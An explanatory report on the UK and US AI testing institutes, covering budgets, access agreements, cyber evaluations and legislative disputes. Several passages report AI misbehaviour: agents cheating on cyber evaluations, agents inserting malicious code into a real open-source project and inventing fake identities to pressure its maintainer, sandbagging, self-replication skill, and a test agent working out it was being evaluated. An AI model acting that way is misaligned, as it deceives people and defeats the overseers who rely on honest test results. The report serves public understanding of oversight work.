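| US CAISI | Up to US$10 million | Financial year 2024, set by Congress |

The American figure dates from the institute's first months, so it doesn't show what US CAISI spends now. The United States, which has most of the leading developers, initially gave its institute a small fraction of what Britain spent. Budgets also leave out non-cash support, such as the UK institute's priority access to national supercomputers, which would be very expensive to rent.

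Staff numbers are harder to compare because institutes count different people. The UK institute had more than 30 technical researchers in May 2024, according to the AI Security Institute, and over a hundred technical experts by October 2026. The EU AI Office had more than 125 staff in 2025, but they included lawyers, economists and people who promote AI research and its use in industry. Only one of its units specialises in safety, so it probably had far fewer technical testers than the UK institute. Staff in a network such as India's are even harder to count, because a professor who spends one day a week on evaluations might be counted as a full member or not at all.

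Salaries need not take up most of an institute's budget. A hundred experts at £200,000 each would cost £20 million, less than a third of the UK institute's £66 million. A government that can afford an institute can therefore usually afford competitive pay, but getting permission to offer it is often harder. Britain lets its institute pay more than the rest of the civil service, though still less than private companies. Even so, Cavanaugh and Camilleri judge that the institute has been effective at bringing top technical people into government. Some specialists will evidently accept lower pay for interesting public work, though perhaps not as low as they would get on the standard German pay scale.

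Even a well-funded institute has to choose its mandate carefully. Cavanaugh and Camilleri want the UK institute to help build a British industry of private AI testers, for example by setting requirements for firms that check models used in critical infrastructure. They acknowledge that this would require ministers to widen its remit, and warn against overstretching its technical staff, whom they consider its most important asset. They think it should not fund research or lead the spread of AI in public services.

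### Should an institute have a right of access?

Britain now has the sharpest dispute over whether an institute should be able to compel developers. The argument against such powers is that developers are more open with scientists than with regulators. A company can show an institute without powers an unfinished model, point out its weaknesses and get free help fixing them. The UK institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities in models before their release, according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri, so developers do benefit from its testing.

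The obvious weakness is that access can stop at any time, as it did for 17 days in September and October 2026 at the White House's request. The reversal lets American developers share models early again without getting into trouble with the Trump administration, according to The Straits Times, but it doesn't require them to share or give Britain a right to access.

On 18 November, British MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee made the case for legislation in *Guardrails for growth* (2026). They praised the UK institute but argued that voluntary cooperation could not guarantee early access to models, the disclosure of incidents, or action if the institute thought a model was dangerous and its developer disagreed. The committee found ten gaps in British law, including the lack of any power to access a model or halt its deployment. It suggested a general legal duty on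 developers to prevent harm, alongside more specific rules.

The disagreement between tester and developer is the most serious of these problems. Even if every company shared every model, the institute could find one unsafe and have no power to stop its release. The committee says the government, which is accountable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. A right of access to models would not by itself give the government that power.

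Campaigners and parliamentarians disagree about who should hold enforcement powers. The campaign group ControlAI wants to turn the UK institute into an independent regulator that could enforce safety standards. In September the Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a single AI regulator "with the teeth to ensure enforcement", covering the whole supply chain and not just frontier models (*Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks*, 2026).

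The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* supports a narrow law on frontier safety but opposes making the UK institute a regulator, because this would threaten its standing as a trusted technical body. It proposes making the institute an arm's-length body, at some distance from ministers. Another authority could then enforce the law. This division of labour is sensible but has the same difficulty as the German plan. Developers will be cautious about what they tell the institute if it passes their secrets to the regulator, but the regulator will know less without that information.

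Ministers have a different objection. On 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, told the BBC that a British AI law could lose the country its access to frontier models. He also said that no single country could pass such a law on its own, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him saying it was "not as easy" as passing a law and expecting the risks to disappear. Officials similarly feared that creating a new regulator could end the UK institute's early access to American tools.

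Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, replied that Parliament could still set the terms for AI sold in Britain. Parliament does have that legal power, but whether companies would accept the terms depends on how much they want British customers. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025, although Meta refused, so the prospect of large fines did not drive the leading American developers out of Europe. But Britain is a much smaller market, and a company might well delay a release there to avoid a demanding test.

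Reynolds's argument is stronger for models that are not on sale, because Parliament cannot easily make a company in California hand over a model that it keeps in its own laboratory. A British law would not have resolved the dispute in September either, because the obstacle was a request from the White House. American developers would have had to choose between two governments, and they would probably have chosen their own. Sales rules also work poorly for open-weight models from China, which anyone in Britain can download.

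The government's position on legislation has shifted. Under Starmer, it agreed that Britain needed AI-specific legislation, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*, a summary from a society for technology lawyers. The government promised to consult on binding rules for companies that build the most powerful models, and to put the institute on a statutory footing while keeping its collaboration with developers voluntary. By 8 July 2026, Narayan was telling Parliament only that legislation could eventually play a part, according to eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents*. He noted that the institute already had early access to recent frontier models.

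In October, after the White House intervened, the government tabled its clause on inspecting AI companies and testing their systems. The business committee had just questioned OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google DeepMind about their work with the UK institute and promised to examine the bill's new protections, according to its *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In early December, Britain still had no law requiring developers to let anyone test a model before release, and Reynolds had rejected such a law.

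The clause and Reynolds's refusal are compatible if ministers want a power they can hold in reserve. A legal duty would make every developer submit every new frontier model, while the clause would let ministers single out a company when they were worried. A reserve power puts less strain on relations with developers and might make them more willing to cooperate voluntarily. But a minister who feared losing access to American models would hesitate to use the power, and if developers knew that, it would give the institute little extra leverage.

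## How institutes get hold of models and test them

Few institutes can demand access to a model, so most testing before release starts with a voluntary agreement. Suppose an American developer has nearly finished training a model and wants to release it within weeks. It gives an institute access, and the institute tests the model for the risks it chooses. The developer then gets a report and a chance to fix the faults, and the institute publishes some of its findings.

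### The agreement

Britain's access to models began with personal contacts. The New York Times traces the UK institute to a 2023 Downing Street meeting between Sunak and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. By July 2026 the institute had "access agreements with the major frontier developers", according to the annual report of DSIT (2026), the science department that set it up.

The AI Security Institute has announced several partnerships on its website. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has signed security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI (MeriTalk, *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI*; Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*).

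| Body | Developer | Date | Publicly described content |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK institute | OpenAI and Anthropic | Under way by September 2025 | Voluntary work on model security |
| UK institute | Google DeepMind | Expanded in December 2025 | Memorandum of understanding on research |
| UK institute | Microsoft | May 2026 | Evaluation of high-risk capabilities, safeguard tests, research on society's resilience |
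| US CAISI | OpenAI and Anthropic | August 2024, later renegotiated | Research and testing |
| US CAISI | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | 5 May 2026 | Evaluation before and after release, targeted research |

The stability of these arrangements depends on politics. US CAISI renegotiated its 2024 agreements to "reflect Trump administration priorities", according to MeriTalk. A developer's promise to one government also doesn't bind another, so the White House was able to interrupt British access in September 2026. None of the agreements in the table is with a Chinese company.

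### The version and the time

Testers may need two versions of the same model. They need the version customers will get to test how well its safeguards hold, and a version that refuses as little as possible to test what it can do, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Developers may therefore supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed under the May 2026 American agreements, according to Digital Policy Alert.

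Testing an early version of a model leaves more time to fix problems. In 2025 the UK institute tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 for misalignment, a tendency to act against its users' or developers' intentions. But a developer can keep training a model after handing over a snapshot, in which case the tested version differs from the one released. If the testers wait for the final version, they have less time before release.

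Institutes can also get access to more than the model itself. By July 2026 the AI Security Institute was trying to defeat the monitoring systems that frontier companies run internally to catch misbehaving AI. This work matters because companies use their strongest models themselves before anyone else can.

Practical limits on access can narrow what institutes test, as happened with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Moonshot released K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The UK institute and US CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. According to US CAISI (2026), the way the model was hosted allowed only some of the usual cyber tests. The estimate of K3's overall hacking ability therefore came from a single set of 41 tasks and was less certain than the estimates for other models.

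### Which risks to test

The UK institute's tests cover cybersecurity, help with biology and chemistry, autonomous behaviour, safeguards and influence over people, according to the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends report factsheet* (2025). US CAISI has also tested some Chinese models for political censorship. An institute can easily miss a danger that nobody has listed for testing, and a result in one area is weak evidence about the others. The UK institute warned that its comparison of how well open and closed models hack could not support conclusions about other abilities.

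The most detailed public results come from tests of hacking. This is probably because a computer can check whether an attack on a simulated network succeeded, while testing whether a model can help someone work with a pathogen requires more care and produces results that are dangerous to publish. The amount of published evidence is therefore a poor guide to which risk is greatest.

Some tests evaluate a safeguard rather than a particular frontier model. In October 2026, the AI Security Institute assessed whether developers could make open-weight protein models safer by removing dangerous material from their training data. The method was effective and selective, but further training could undo it. This result helps governments judge policy because a safeguard for an open-weight model has to survive changes made by anyone who downloads it.

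### The test runs

One of the UK institute's two main kinds of hacking test is a set of narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. For its 2026 comparison of open and closed models, the institute used 70 of its 96 tasks so that it could compare the results with older ones. Of the 70, 18 were for people with technical skills but little security experience, 25 for apprentices, 19 for practitioners and 8 for experts with at least ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task and could process up to 2.5 million tokens (short pieces of text, often parts of words) per attempt.

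The second kind is a cyber range, a simulated network that the model attacks on its own. "The Last Ones", the range on which Mythos had done so well, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network of about 20 machines. Each model gets ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens, and the testers record how many steps it completes. This tests whether a model can combine its skills over a long operation, which the narrow tasks cannot do.

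The computing is surprisingly cheap. According to the AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, one full attempt on the range cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Ten attempts would therefore cost about:

10 × $85 = $850 with Opus 4.5

10 × $1.19 = $11.90 with DeepSeek V4-Pro

The experts who design the network and work out why a model failed are the greater expense. A model that stops at step 11 may lack the skills to break into the next machine, or it may have failed to keep track of its plan.

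#### Inspect

The UK institute runs tests with Inspect, software it released to the public in 2024. Inspect lets testers write instructions for a model, give it tools, hold an exchange over several turns, and use another model to grade the answers. The institute has since added collections of ready-made tests, a secure environment for running AI agents, and Inspect Scout, which searches the long records agents produce.

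Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that several other national institutes use Inspect, as do independent evaluators in the United States and elsewhere. A test written in one country can then run in another with little extra work. Common software doesn't guarantee comparable results, because testers can still choose different instructions, tools and token limits. Using one model to grade another is also risky, and the AI Security Institute has published a statistical method for checking how reliable such graders are.

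#### Cheating and escapes

Models sometimes pass a test without showing the skill it is meant to measure. In July 2026 the AI Security Institute reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A person may have to read the record of a test to tell a real success from a false one, but agents now produce more text than people can read. The institute has released another tool, Transect, to help evaluators decide which parts to check.

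A worse failure came to light in the summer of 2026. During routine British tests, AI agents built on Anthropic and OpenAI models tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake online identities to press its maintainer to approve the code, according to Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*. The institute was set up to protect the public, but its tests exposed outsiders to the behaviour it was supposed to study safely.

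The institute disclosed the incident and began to tighten its test environment, though in October it said that some of this work remained. An institute that asks companies to contain their models carefully has to meet the same standard itself. The incident also led the institute to build a new evaluation for the same behaviour. In simulations, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks of this kind more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

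### The report, the fixes and the public version

After testing, the institute tells the developer what it found, and the developer decides what to do about it. In a review of its work in 2025, the AI Security Institute reported that red-teaming with OpenAI and Anthropic on biological risks had revealed dozens of vulnerabilities, including new "universal jailbreaks". A universal jailbreak works on many harmful requests, so it is more serious than one that works on only a single request.

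Counts like these are hard to interpret, because testers can count every successful attempt or group thousands of them under one underlying fault. Another exercise in the same review, with the security company Gray Swan, found 62,000 vulnerabilities in AI agents, far more than the biological work did, but the difference doesn't measure their relative importance. It would be more informative to know how serious the faults were and how many the developers fixed.

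A fix can also be too narrow. If a developer blocks just the exact prompts in a report, slightly different prompts may still exploit the same weakness. The institute can check by retesting, but only if the developer gives it the revised model in time. In February 2026 the AI Security Institute described an automated attack that worked against the best-defended systems, so even those systems still had general weaknesses.

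The public version of a test report leaves out much of what the developer learns. The joint British and American tests of an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024 were an early example of institutes publishing results for named models. The UK institute did so again for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in 2026. Other publications are less specific. The Kimi K3 assessment compared the Chinese model with "top, unnamed US models" (Shen, 2026, *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

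### Two years of British results

The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, is the broadest public account of British testing. It draws on evaluations since November 2023 and mostly gives combined results, according to techUK's *UK AI Security Institute releases inaugural Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025).

Success on software tasks that take a person an hour rose from under 5% to more than 40% in two years, according to DIGIT. In 2025 a model completed an expert-level cyber task for the first time. The length of some cyber tasks that models could finish without help was doubling about every eight months. If that rate held for two years, the length would grow eightfold:

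2^(24 ÷ 8) = 2³ = 8

By May 2026, the AI Security Institute had found that the doubling time had shortened and that recent models exceeded even the newer trend.

Models also improved sharply on tests of whether they could escape human control. The AI Security Institute reports that success on self-replication tasks, which test skills a model would need to copy itself elsewhere, rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. Some models could also "sandbag", or deliberately do badly on a test, when testers told them to. These results remove one reason for confidence, that models lacked the skills to escape or hide their abilities, but they don't show that a model would try to do either on its own.

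The time the institute's testers needed to find a universal jailbreak rose from minutes to several hours over several generations of models, according to Computer Weekly. But safeguards varied greatly between models, and the testers eventually got past those of every system they tried. Several hours of expert work may deter a casual user but not a determined group, and someone who finds a jailbreak can share it.

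### How far open models trail

The AI Security Institute measures how far open models trail closed ones in hacking ability by finding an older closed model that scores about the same as a new open one, then counting the months between their releases. By July 2026 the gap had narrowed to 4 to 7 months, which is also the time defenders have to prepare. On the narrow tasks, GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the cyber range it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. The institute gives the range result less weight because it has far fewer ranges than narrow tasks.

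US CAISI has used a similar comparison for Chinese models' general ability. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks in five areas and found it about as capable as GPT-5, according to Digital Today. Digital Watch reports that the evaluation put DeepSeek V4 eight months behind the US frontier. US CAISI also found GLM-5.2's overall abilities similar to those of GPT-5.2, which was about six months older.

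| Open-weight model | Tester and test | Closed model used for comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | UK institute, narrow cyber tasks | Similar to Opus 4.5, November 2025 | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK institute, cyber range | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Over 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | US CAISI, general ability | Similar to GPT-5, August 2025 | 8 months |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | UK institute, narrow cyber tasks | Similar to Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months |
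| GLM-5.2 | UK institute, cyber range | Similar to Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | US CAISI, general ability | Similar to GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months |

DeepSeek estimated in its own paper that V4 was three to six months behind the frontier, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*. Estimates for V4 range from three months to eight, so a minister who hears a single number should ask which test produced it. An American agency has some reason to favour a large gap, and a Chinese developer has some reason to favour a small one. The British result on narrow tasks was five months, which falls within DeepSeek's estimate, while the result on the cyber range is closer to the American figure.

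The July estimate came with a warning that nobody knew how soon an open model would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, which in April 2026 had made some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that the UK institute had ever seen. On 8 December the institute reported that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in October, performed about as well as Anthropic's Mythos 5 from June on three new, better-defended ranges. The AI Security Institute's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) concludes that the gap has "broadly held". Kimi K3.1 Pro was released four months after Mythos 5, and Moonshot published its weights five months after Mythos 5's release.

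A steady gap does little to help defenders if the abilities on both sides of it keep growing. Hospitals and small firms have about as much time to prepare as before, but the attacks they have to prepare for are much stronger.

### US tests of Chinese models

US CAISI's published evaluations of Chinese models measure more than ability. Its first study of DeepSeek, in 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. According to Digital Watch's *US AI models outperform Chinese rival DeepSeek*, the DeepSeek models were easier to hijack and jailbreak than the American ones, and repeated inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives four times as often. Their downloads had nevertheless risen nearly 1,000% since January of that year.

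A later study, of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking, found heavy censorship in Chinese but relatively little in English, Spanish or Arabic, so a test in English alone would have missed most of it. US CAISI also found that K2 Thinking had only a tenth as many downloads a month after its release as DeepSeek R1 had at the same age. Adoption affects risk because a flawed model does less damage if few people use it.

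These studies can help American officials decide what to buy, and NIST says US CAISI has an agreement to support evaluations of AI for federal procurement. But the US government also wants American AI to dominate the market, so buyers in other countries have reason to seek a second evaluation.

The Kimi K3 assessment provided one, because the British took part. It included ExploitBench, a public test developed at Carnegie Mellon University that measures how far a model can get in turning known flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser into working attacks. K3 scored 32%, GLM-5.2 scored 24%, and the top American models averaged 76.2%. The best American models took full control of the program, the most serious result, in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks, while K3 never did.

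The testers had disabled the American models' outer safeguards, so the comparison measured maximum ability, not what an ordinary user could get. K3's own safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attacks, which could make it more useful to a criminal than a more capable model that refuses.

On "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, and completed the whole attack once in ten attempts. The two best closed models in earlier tests had completed it six and seven times. With only ten attempts, the 95% confidence interval for K3's success rate runs from under 1% to about 45%. But one success shows that the model can complete the attack, and an attacker can keep trying by paying for more computing.

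### What testing has changed

#### Faults and releases

The best-supported effect of testing is on safeguards. Narayan said when the Trends Report came out that the institute worked with developers to find vulnerabilities and "fix them before they are widely used", according to the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. Jailbreaks have taken longer to find, which fits that claim. But developers also have their own testers and commercial reasons to improve safeguards, so the trend doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the institute.

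There is much less evidence that testing has altered releases. In the annual report, DSIT's top official credits the institute with testing models, signing access agreements, publishing its findings and hiring staff. He does not mention any release that a developer delayed or restricted because of the institute's results. The department places the institute's work under the goal of "technology you can trust", whose only key indicator is how many adults report seeing potentially harmful content online. That figure could rise or fall regardless of how good frontier testing is.

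A better indicator would be the share of serious faults that developers fixed before release. The institute would have to weight faults by severity, or a developer could improve its score by fixing the easy ones and leaving the dangerous ones.

#### The letter to the Prime Minister

Testing has kept ministers informed. On 29 November 2026 the institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, sent Burnham a four-page letter, which his office published the next day. They wrote that current safety techniques had "significant limitations", with "no reliable evidence" that they would be adequate for much more capable systems. AI companies were increasingly using AI to build their next models, and the prospect of AI improving itself without human involvement had come "a lot closer in recent months", according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for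 global action* (2026).

The directors believed that AI's abilities could outpace people's ability to oversee and control it, though they stressed that they were highly uncertain. The institute's published work makes this forecast plausible, since testers have found ways past every system's safeguards and models' skills have risen quickly. But tests of today's models cannot show whether researchers will invent better methods of control in time.

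Burnham read the conclusion to a parliamentary committee on 30 November and told MPs that the world was approaching a dangerous tipping point. He wanted the G20 to agree on principles including human control, transparency and independent verification of AI development. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), he urged nations to unite behind the principle that humans must always keep control of AI systems.

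The letter gave the Prime Minister technical backing for a position that AI companies could not easily dismiss as uninformed. It is unclear how much the letter changed his mind, because he had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind the day before it was dated. The letter also did not settle domestic policy. Six days after Burnham's appearance, his business secretary was still arguing against a British AI law.

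### Objections to relying on tests

#### Tests can miss abilities

A low score may mean that a model lacks a skill, or that the testers failed to bring it out, for example because they set token limits too low. The AI Security Institute found that raising these limits changed the measured ability of AI agents, the difficulty of the tasks they could solve and how fast frontier models seemed to be improving. The institute also thinks it slightly underestimated the open models in its July comparison, because it did not tune its set-up to get their best performance.

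Other errors make models look more capable than they are. Cheating inflates scores, and "The Last Ones" has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so success there doesn't prove that a model could break into a well-protected bank. Testers can reply that evaluations are still useful for finding danger, since a model that completes a difficult attack without cheating has demonstrated a dangerous ability. A failed attempt is much weaker evidence that a model is safe. Larger budgets and repeated testing reduce the uncertainty but don't remove it.

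#### Models may know that they are in a test

An OpenAI researcher with more than 15 years in the field argues in *Personal Statement on AI Risk* that models are becoming so aware of their situation that "we are losing the ability to evaluate them". If models behave well only when they believe people are watching, future tests will make them look safer than they are.

British experiments give this worry some support, though the evidence comes from one agent in one environment. In April 2026 the AI Security Institute put an agent called OpenClaw in a closed test environment and tried to keep it from learning where it was. The agent still identified the institute by name, inferred who was operating it and reconstructed part of the institute's research history.

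Models' awareness that they are being tested undermines some evaluations more than others. A model that knows it is in a hacking test may still try its best, so its score remains informative unless it sandbags, meaning it deliberately underperforms. The institute has therefore compared ten methods of detecting sandbagging. Tests of how a model chooses to behave are more vulnerable. Bad behaviour in such a test is still a warning, as the attack on the open-source project was, but good behaviour becomes weaker evidence as models get better at recognising tests. More realistic environments would help, though they also make an agent's escape more dangerous.

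#### Access is short

Institutes have only a few weeks before release to examine a system that can write software, plan attacks and answer questions in dozens of languages. Developers set the release date and are racing one another. An institute can save time by preparing its tests in advance and running them automatically. The UK institute has also released a tool that stops a test once the result is precise enough and directs computing power to where results are still uncertain.

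That helps with known risks but leaves little time to investigate a surprise. The American agreements partly address this by also covering evaluation after release. A fault found in a closed model in the third month after release is still worth reporting, because the developer can change or withdraw the model. By then it is too late to do either for an open-weight model, so open-weight models need the longest testing before release. However, the institutes have no agreement with most of the companies that build them.

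#### Results are partly secret

Outsiders cannot check a result if they don't know which model the institute tested or how. Secrecy also makes it hard to tell whether an institute is being tough on companies whose cooperation it needs. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of a jailbreak would help attackers, and developers would share less if their trade secrets might appear in a public report.

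Parliament could check the secret work on the public's behalf, but it has had trouble arranging a meeting with the institute. In September 2026 a committee studying AI and the workforce complained that the institute had taken almost two months to respond to its request for a meeting, and then offered a date when MPs were away. In its letter, published by UK Parliament, the committee demanded a new date by 15 September. The institute's secrecy is easier to defend if elected representatives can question its staff, though a slow reply doesn't prove a cover-up.

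The institutes could also publish more without helping attackers. For each model, they could report which version they tested, how many days they had, and what share of the serious faults the developer had fixed by release. That would embarrass some developers, who could then stop sharing their models if their agreements are voluntary.

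## How the UK and US institutes moved from safety to security

In the first half of 2025, the British and American governments removed "safety" from their institutes' names. Officials use "safety" to cover serious harm of any kind from AI, including harm from a model that malfunctions or acts against its developer's intentions. "Security" implies an adversary, such as a criminal, a terrorist or a hostile state. The two overlap. A test of a model's hacking skill serves both, for example, so the new names don't necessarily mean that the institutes' work has changed.

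The work changed little in Britain and more in the United States, where the largest change came a year after the institute was renamed. In June 2026 President Donald Trump gave the decisive role in judging models' hacking ability to the director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the country's signals intelligence service.

### Britain in February 2025

Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the British institute's new name on 14 February 2025, during the Munich Security Conference. In the 2023 founding paper, the previous government had given the institute four things to test: abilities that could help an attacker, effects on society, the security of AI systems themselves, and the risk of people losing control of them. The government expected the work on society to cover biased answers and discrimination.

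Kyle dropped bias and freedom of speech from the UK institute's work. He kept its work on chemical and biological weapons and cyberattacks, and added a team, shared with the Home Office, to research criminal uses of AI such as fraud and child sexual abuse.

Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and it mostly didn't. Ten months later the institute published its results on self-replication and sandbagging, which a model might do without any hostile user. The directors' letter to Andy Burnham in November 2026 was largely about whether people can keep control of AI. The UK institute has kept studying loss of control, a classic concern of safety researchers, although its name now refers to security.

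The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, objected to the removal of bias from the UK institute's remit and asked who would now deal with such harms. Britain has regulators for equality and data protection, but they lack the UK institute's early access to frontier models. The UK institute had published little on bias by then, however, so Kyle was mostly dropping planned work.

### The United States in June 2025

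The Trump administration withdrew the American institute's original instructions before renaming it. On 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, Trump rescinded President Joe Biden's executive order, which had set the institute's first tasks. In March the magazine *Wired* reported that NIST, the standards agency that houses the institute, had removed "AI safety" and "AI fairness" from its instructions to outside research partners and asked them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias" instead. One researcher told the magazine that discriminatory algorithms might now go unchecked.

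Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, announced the new name in June. He complained that officials had used national security as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and said that such standards would no longer hold innovators back. He objected to the rules that might follow from testing models, but kept national security as the main reason for the tests.

NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* sets out the resulting remit. US CAISI makes voluntary agreements with developers and leads "unclassified evaluations" of AI capabilities that could threaten national security. It concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. It also assesses rivals' models, checks them for hidden backdoors, and tracks other countries' progress. Abroad, its job is to resist "burdensome and unnecessary regulation"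 of American technology and help the United States dominate international standards.

| | UK institute, February 2025 | US CAISI, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Dropped | Bias and freedom of speech | Guidance for regulators on discrimination, privacy and watermarks |
| Kept | Tests of hacking, chemical and biological risks, safeguards and loss of control | Voluntary agreements with developers; tests of hacking, biological and chemical risks |
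| Added | A team on criminal uses, shared with the Home Office | Assessments of foreign models and of international competition; resistance to foreign regulation |

"Security" describes only part of how the American institute changed. In March 2026 US CAISI's chief of staff, Andrew Kane, presented five focus areas to an advisory committee, according to NIST (2026). Two were the secure deployment of American AI and its protection from adversaries. The other three were spreading AI through the American economy, encouraging its adoption abroad, and tracking competition with China. Promoting AI is thus one of US CAISI's tasks, whereas the British government does most of that work outside its institute.

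The word "demonstrable" also mattered in 2025, because testers could already show that a model helped with hacking, while a model escaping its developer's control was still largely hypothetical. An official who wanted to avoid speculation could reasonably leave loss of control aside. After the break-ins and escapes of 2026, US CAISI could study it as a demonstrable risk without any change to its remit.

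In the autumn of 2026, US CAISI took its third name, officially becoming the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. Trump had ordered the government to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", as reported in *Trump Order Renames AI To Super Intelligence* (Leong, 2026). Some experts find the term more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). The new name seems to have changed nothing by itself. NIST still introduces the center as industry's "primary point of contact" in the government, as it did on the page it kept under the earlier name, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI)*.

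### The order of June 2026

The change in who does the work began on 2 June 2026, when Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Much of the order is about defence. Trump told agencies to strengthen government networks, help rural hospitals and community banks get better cyber tools, and set up a clearinghouse where companies and officials can coordinate fixes for software flaws. The order's third section covers testing new models.

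A developer training a model that may turn out to be very good at hacking can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". Officials measure its abilities with classified benchmarks, and the director of the NSA decides whether it passes the threshold, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of the federal cybersecurity agency and others.

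If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "trusted partners". The developer and the government together choose these organisations, which get the model early partly so that they can use it to protect critical infrastructure. A release to the general public may come later still, which would leave another chance to find faults first.

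Every step is voluntary, and Trump expressly ruled out using this section of the order to create a licence or permit for new models. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) reports that an earlier draft would have given the government 90 days. The final order sets a maximum of 30, so a developer could offer five and still be within its terms.

The test for coverage also measures only cyber ability, so it would exclude a model that could greatly help someone make a pathogen but was mediocre at hacking. Developers can't see the threshold in advance, though the agencies may share their assessments with developers.

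The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies other gaps. Major developers might decline to take part, and 30 days might be too short to find the risks. The government would also be storing sensitive details of the most capable models, which would make its systems attractive to spies. Trump added no money for the new duties, so agencies have to pay for them from existing budgets.

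The administration also has means of control outside the voluntary scheme. The Congressional Research Service notes that it had required Anthropic to suspend access to a frontier model with advanced cyber abilities. A developer that knows this may be more willing to volunteer, but it may also hesitate to show officials how dangerous its next model is.

The government also wants to use the models it is judging. On 5 June Trump issued a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the best frontier models widely available to their staff. The NSA breaks into foreign networks, so a model with exceptional hacking skill is useful to it as well as hazardous. The agency has the expertise to recognise such skill, but its interest in using the model could influence what it recommends about release. Trump did not assign anyone outside the security agencies to check its decision.

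### A framework nobody outside can read

The agencies had 60 days, until 1 August, to design the framework. According to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed on 3 August that they had finished it and would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details. Stanciuc (2026), in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, describes the tests as measuring models' offensive cyber abilities before wider release.

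The Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the administration in September. But the Office of the National Cyber Director later declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The public therefore knows the outline from Trump's order but not the threshold, the tests or how the agencies divide the work.

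### What is left for US CAISI

Trump did not name US CAISI in the order. He put the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security in charge of the testing section. They must consult several bodies, including the Department of Commerce, acting through NIST's director. The order does not include Commerce in its list of bodies for the NSA director to consult before deciding whether a model is covered.

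US CAISI still plays a role in the framework for testing models before deployment, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which does not specify the role. US CAISI leads only unclassified evaluations, so it isn't responsible for the classified benchmarks, but it is supposed to help the intelligence agencies and others develop methods. It also has its own agreements with five leading developers, and it covers biology and chemistry, which the order's threshold leaves out. US CAISI most likely contributes methods and relationships with companies, while the NSA makes the decisions about hacking.

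Meanwhile US CAISI was losing leaders and control over its own work. In April 2026 the administration hired a director and fired him within days, and his replacement resigned after a few months. NIST's head has been filling in since. Around April, Lutnick invited two White House officials, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to help manage the centre. In October Reuters, citing The Information, reported that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and answer to Kratsios and Cairncross. A White House official attributed the move to coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

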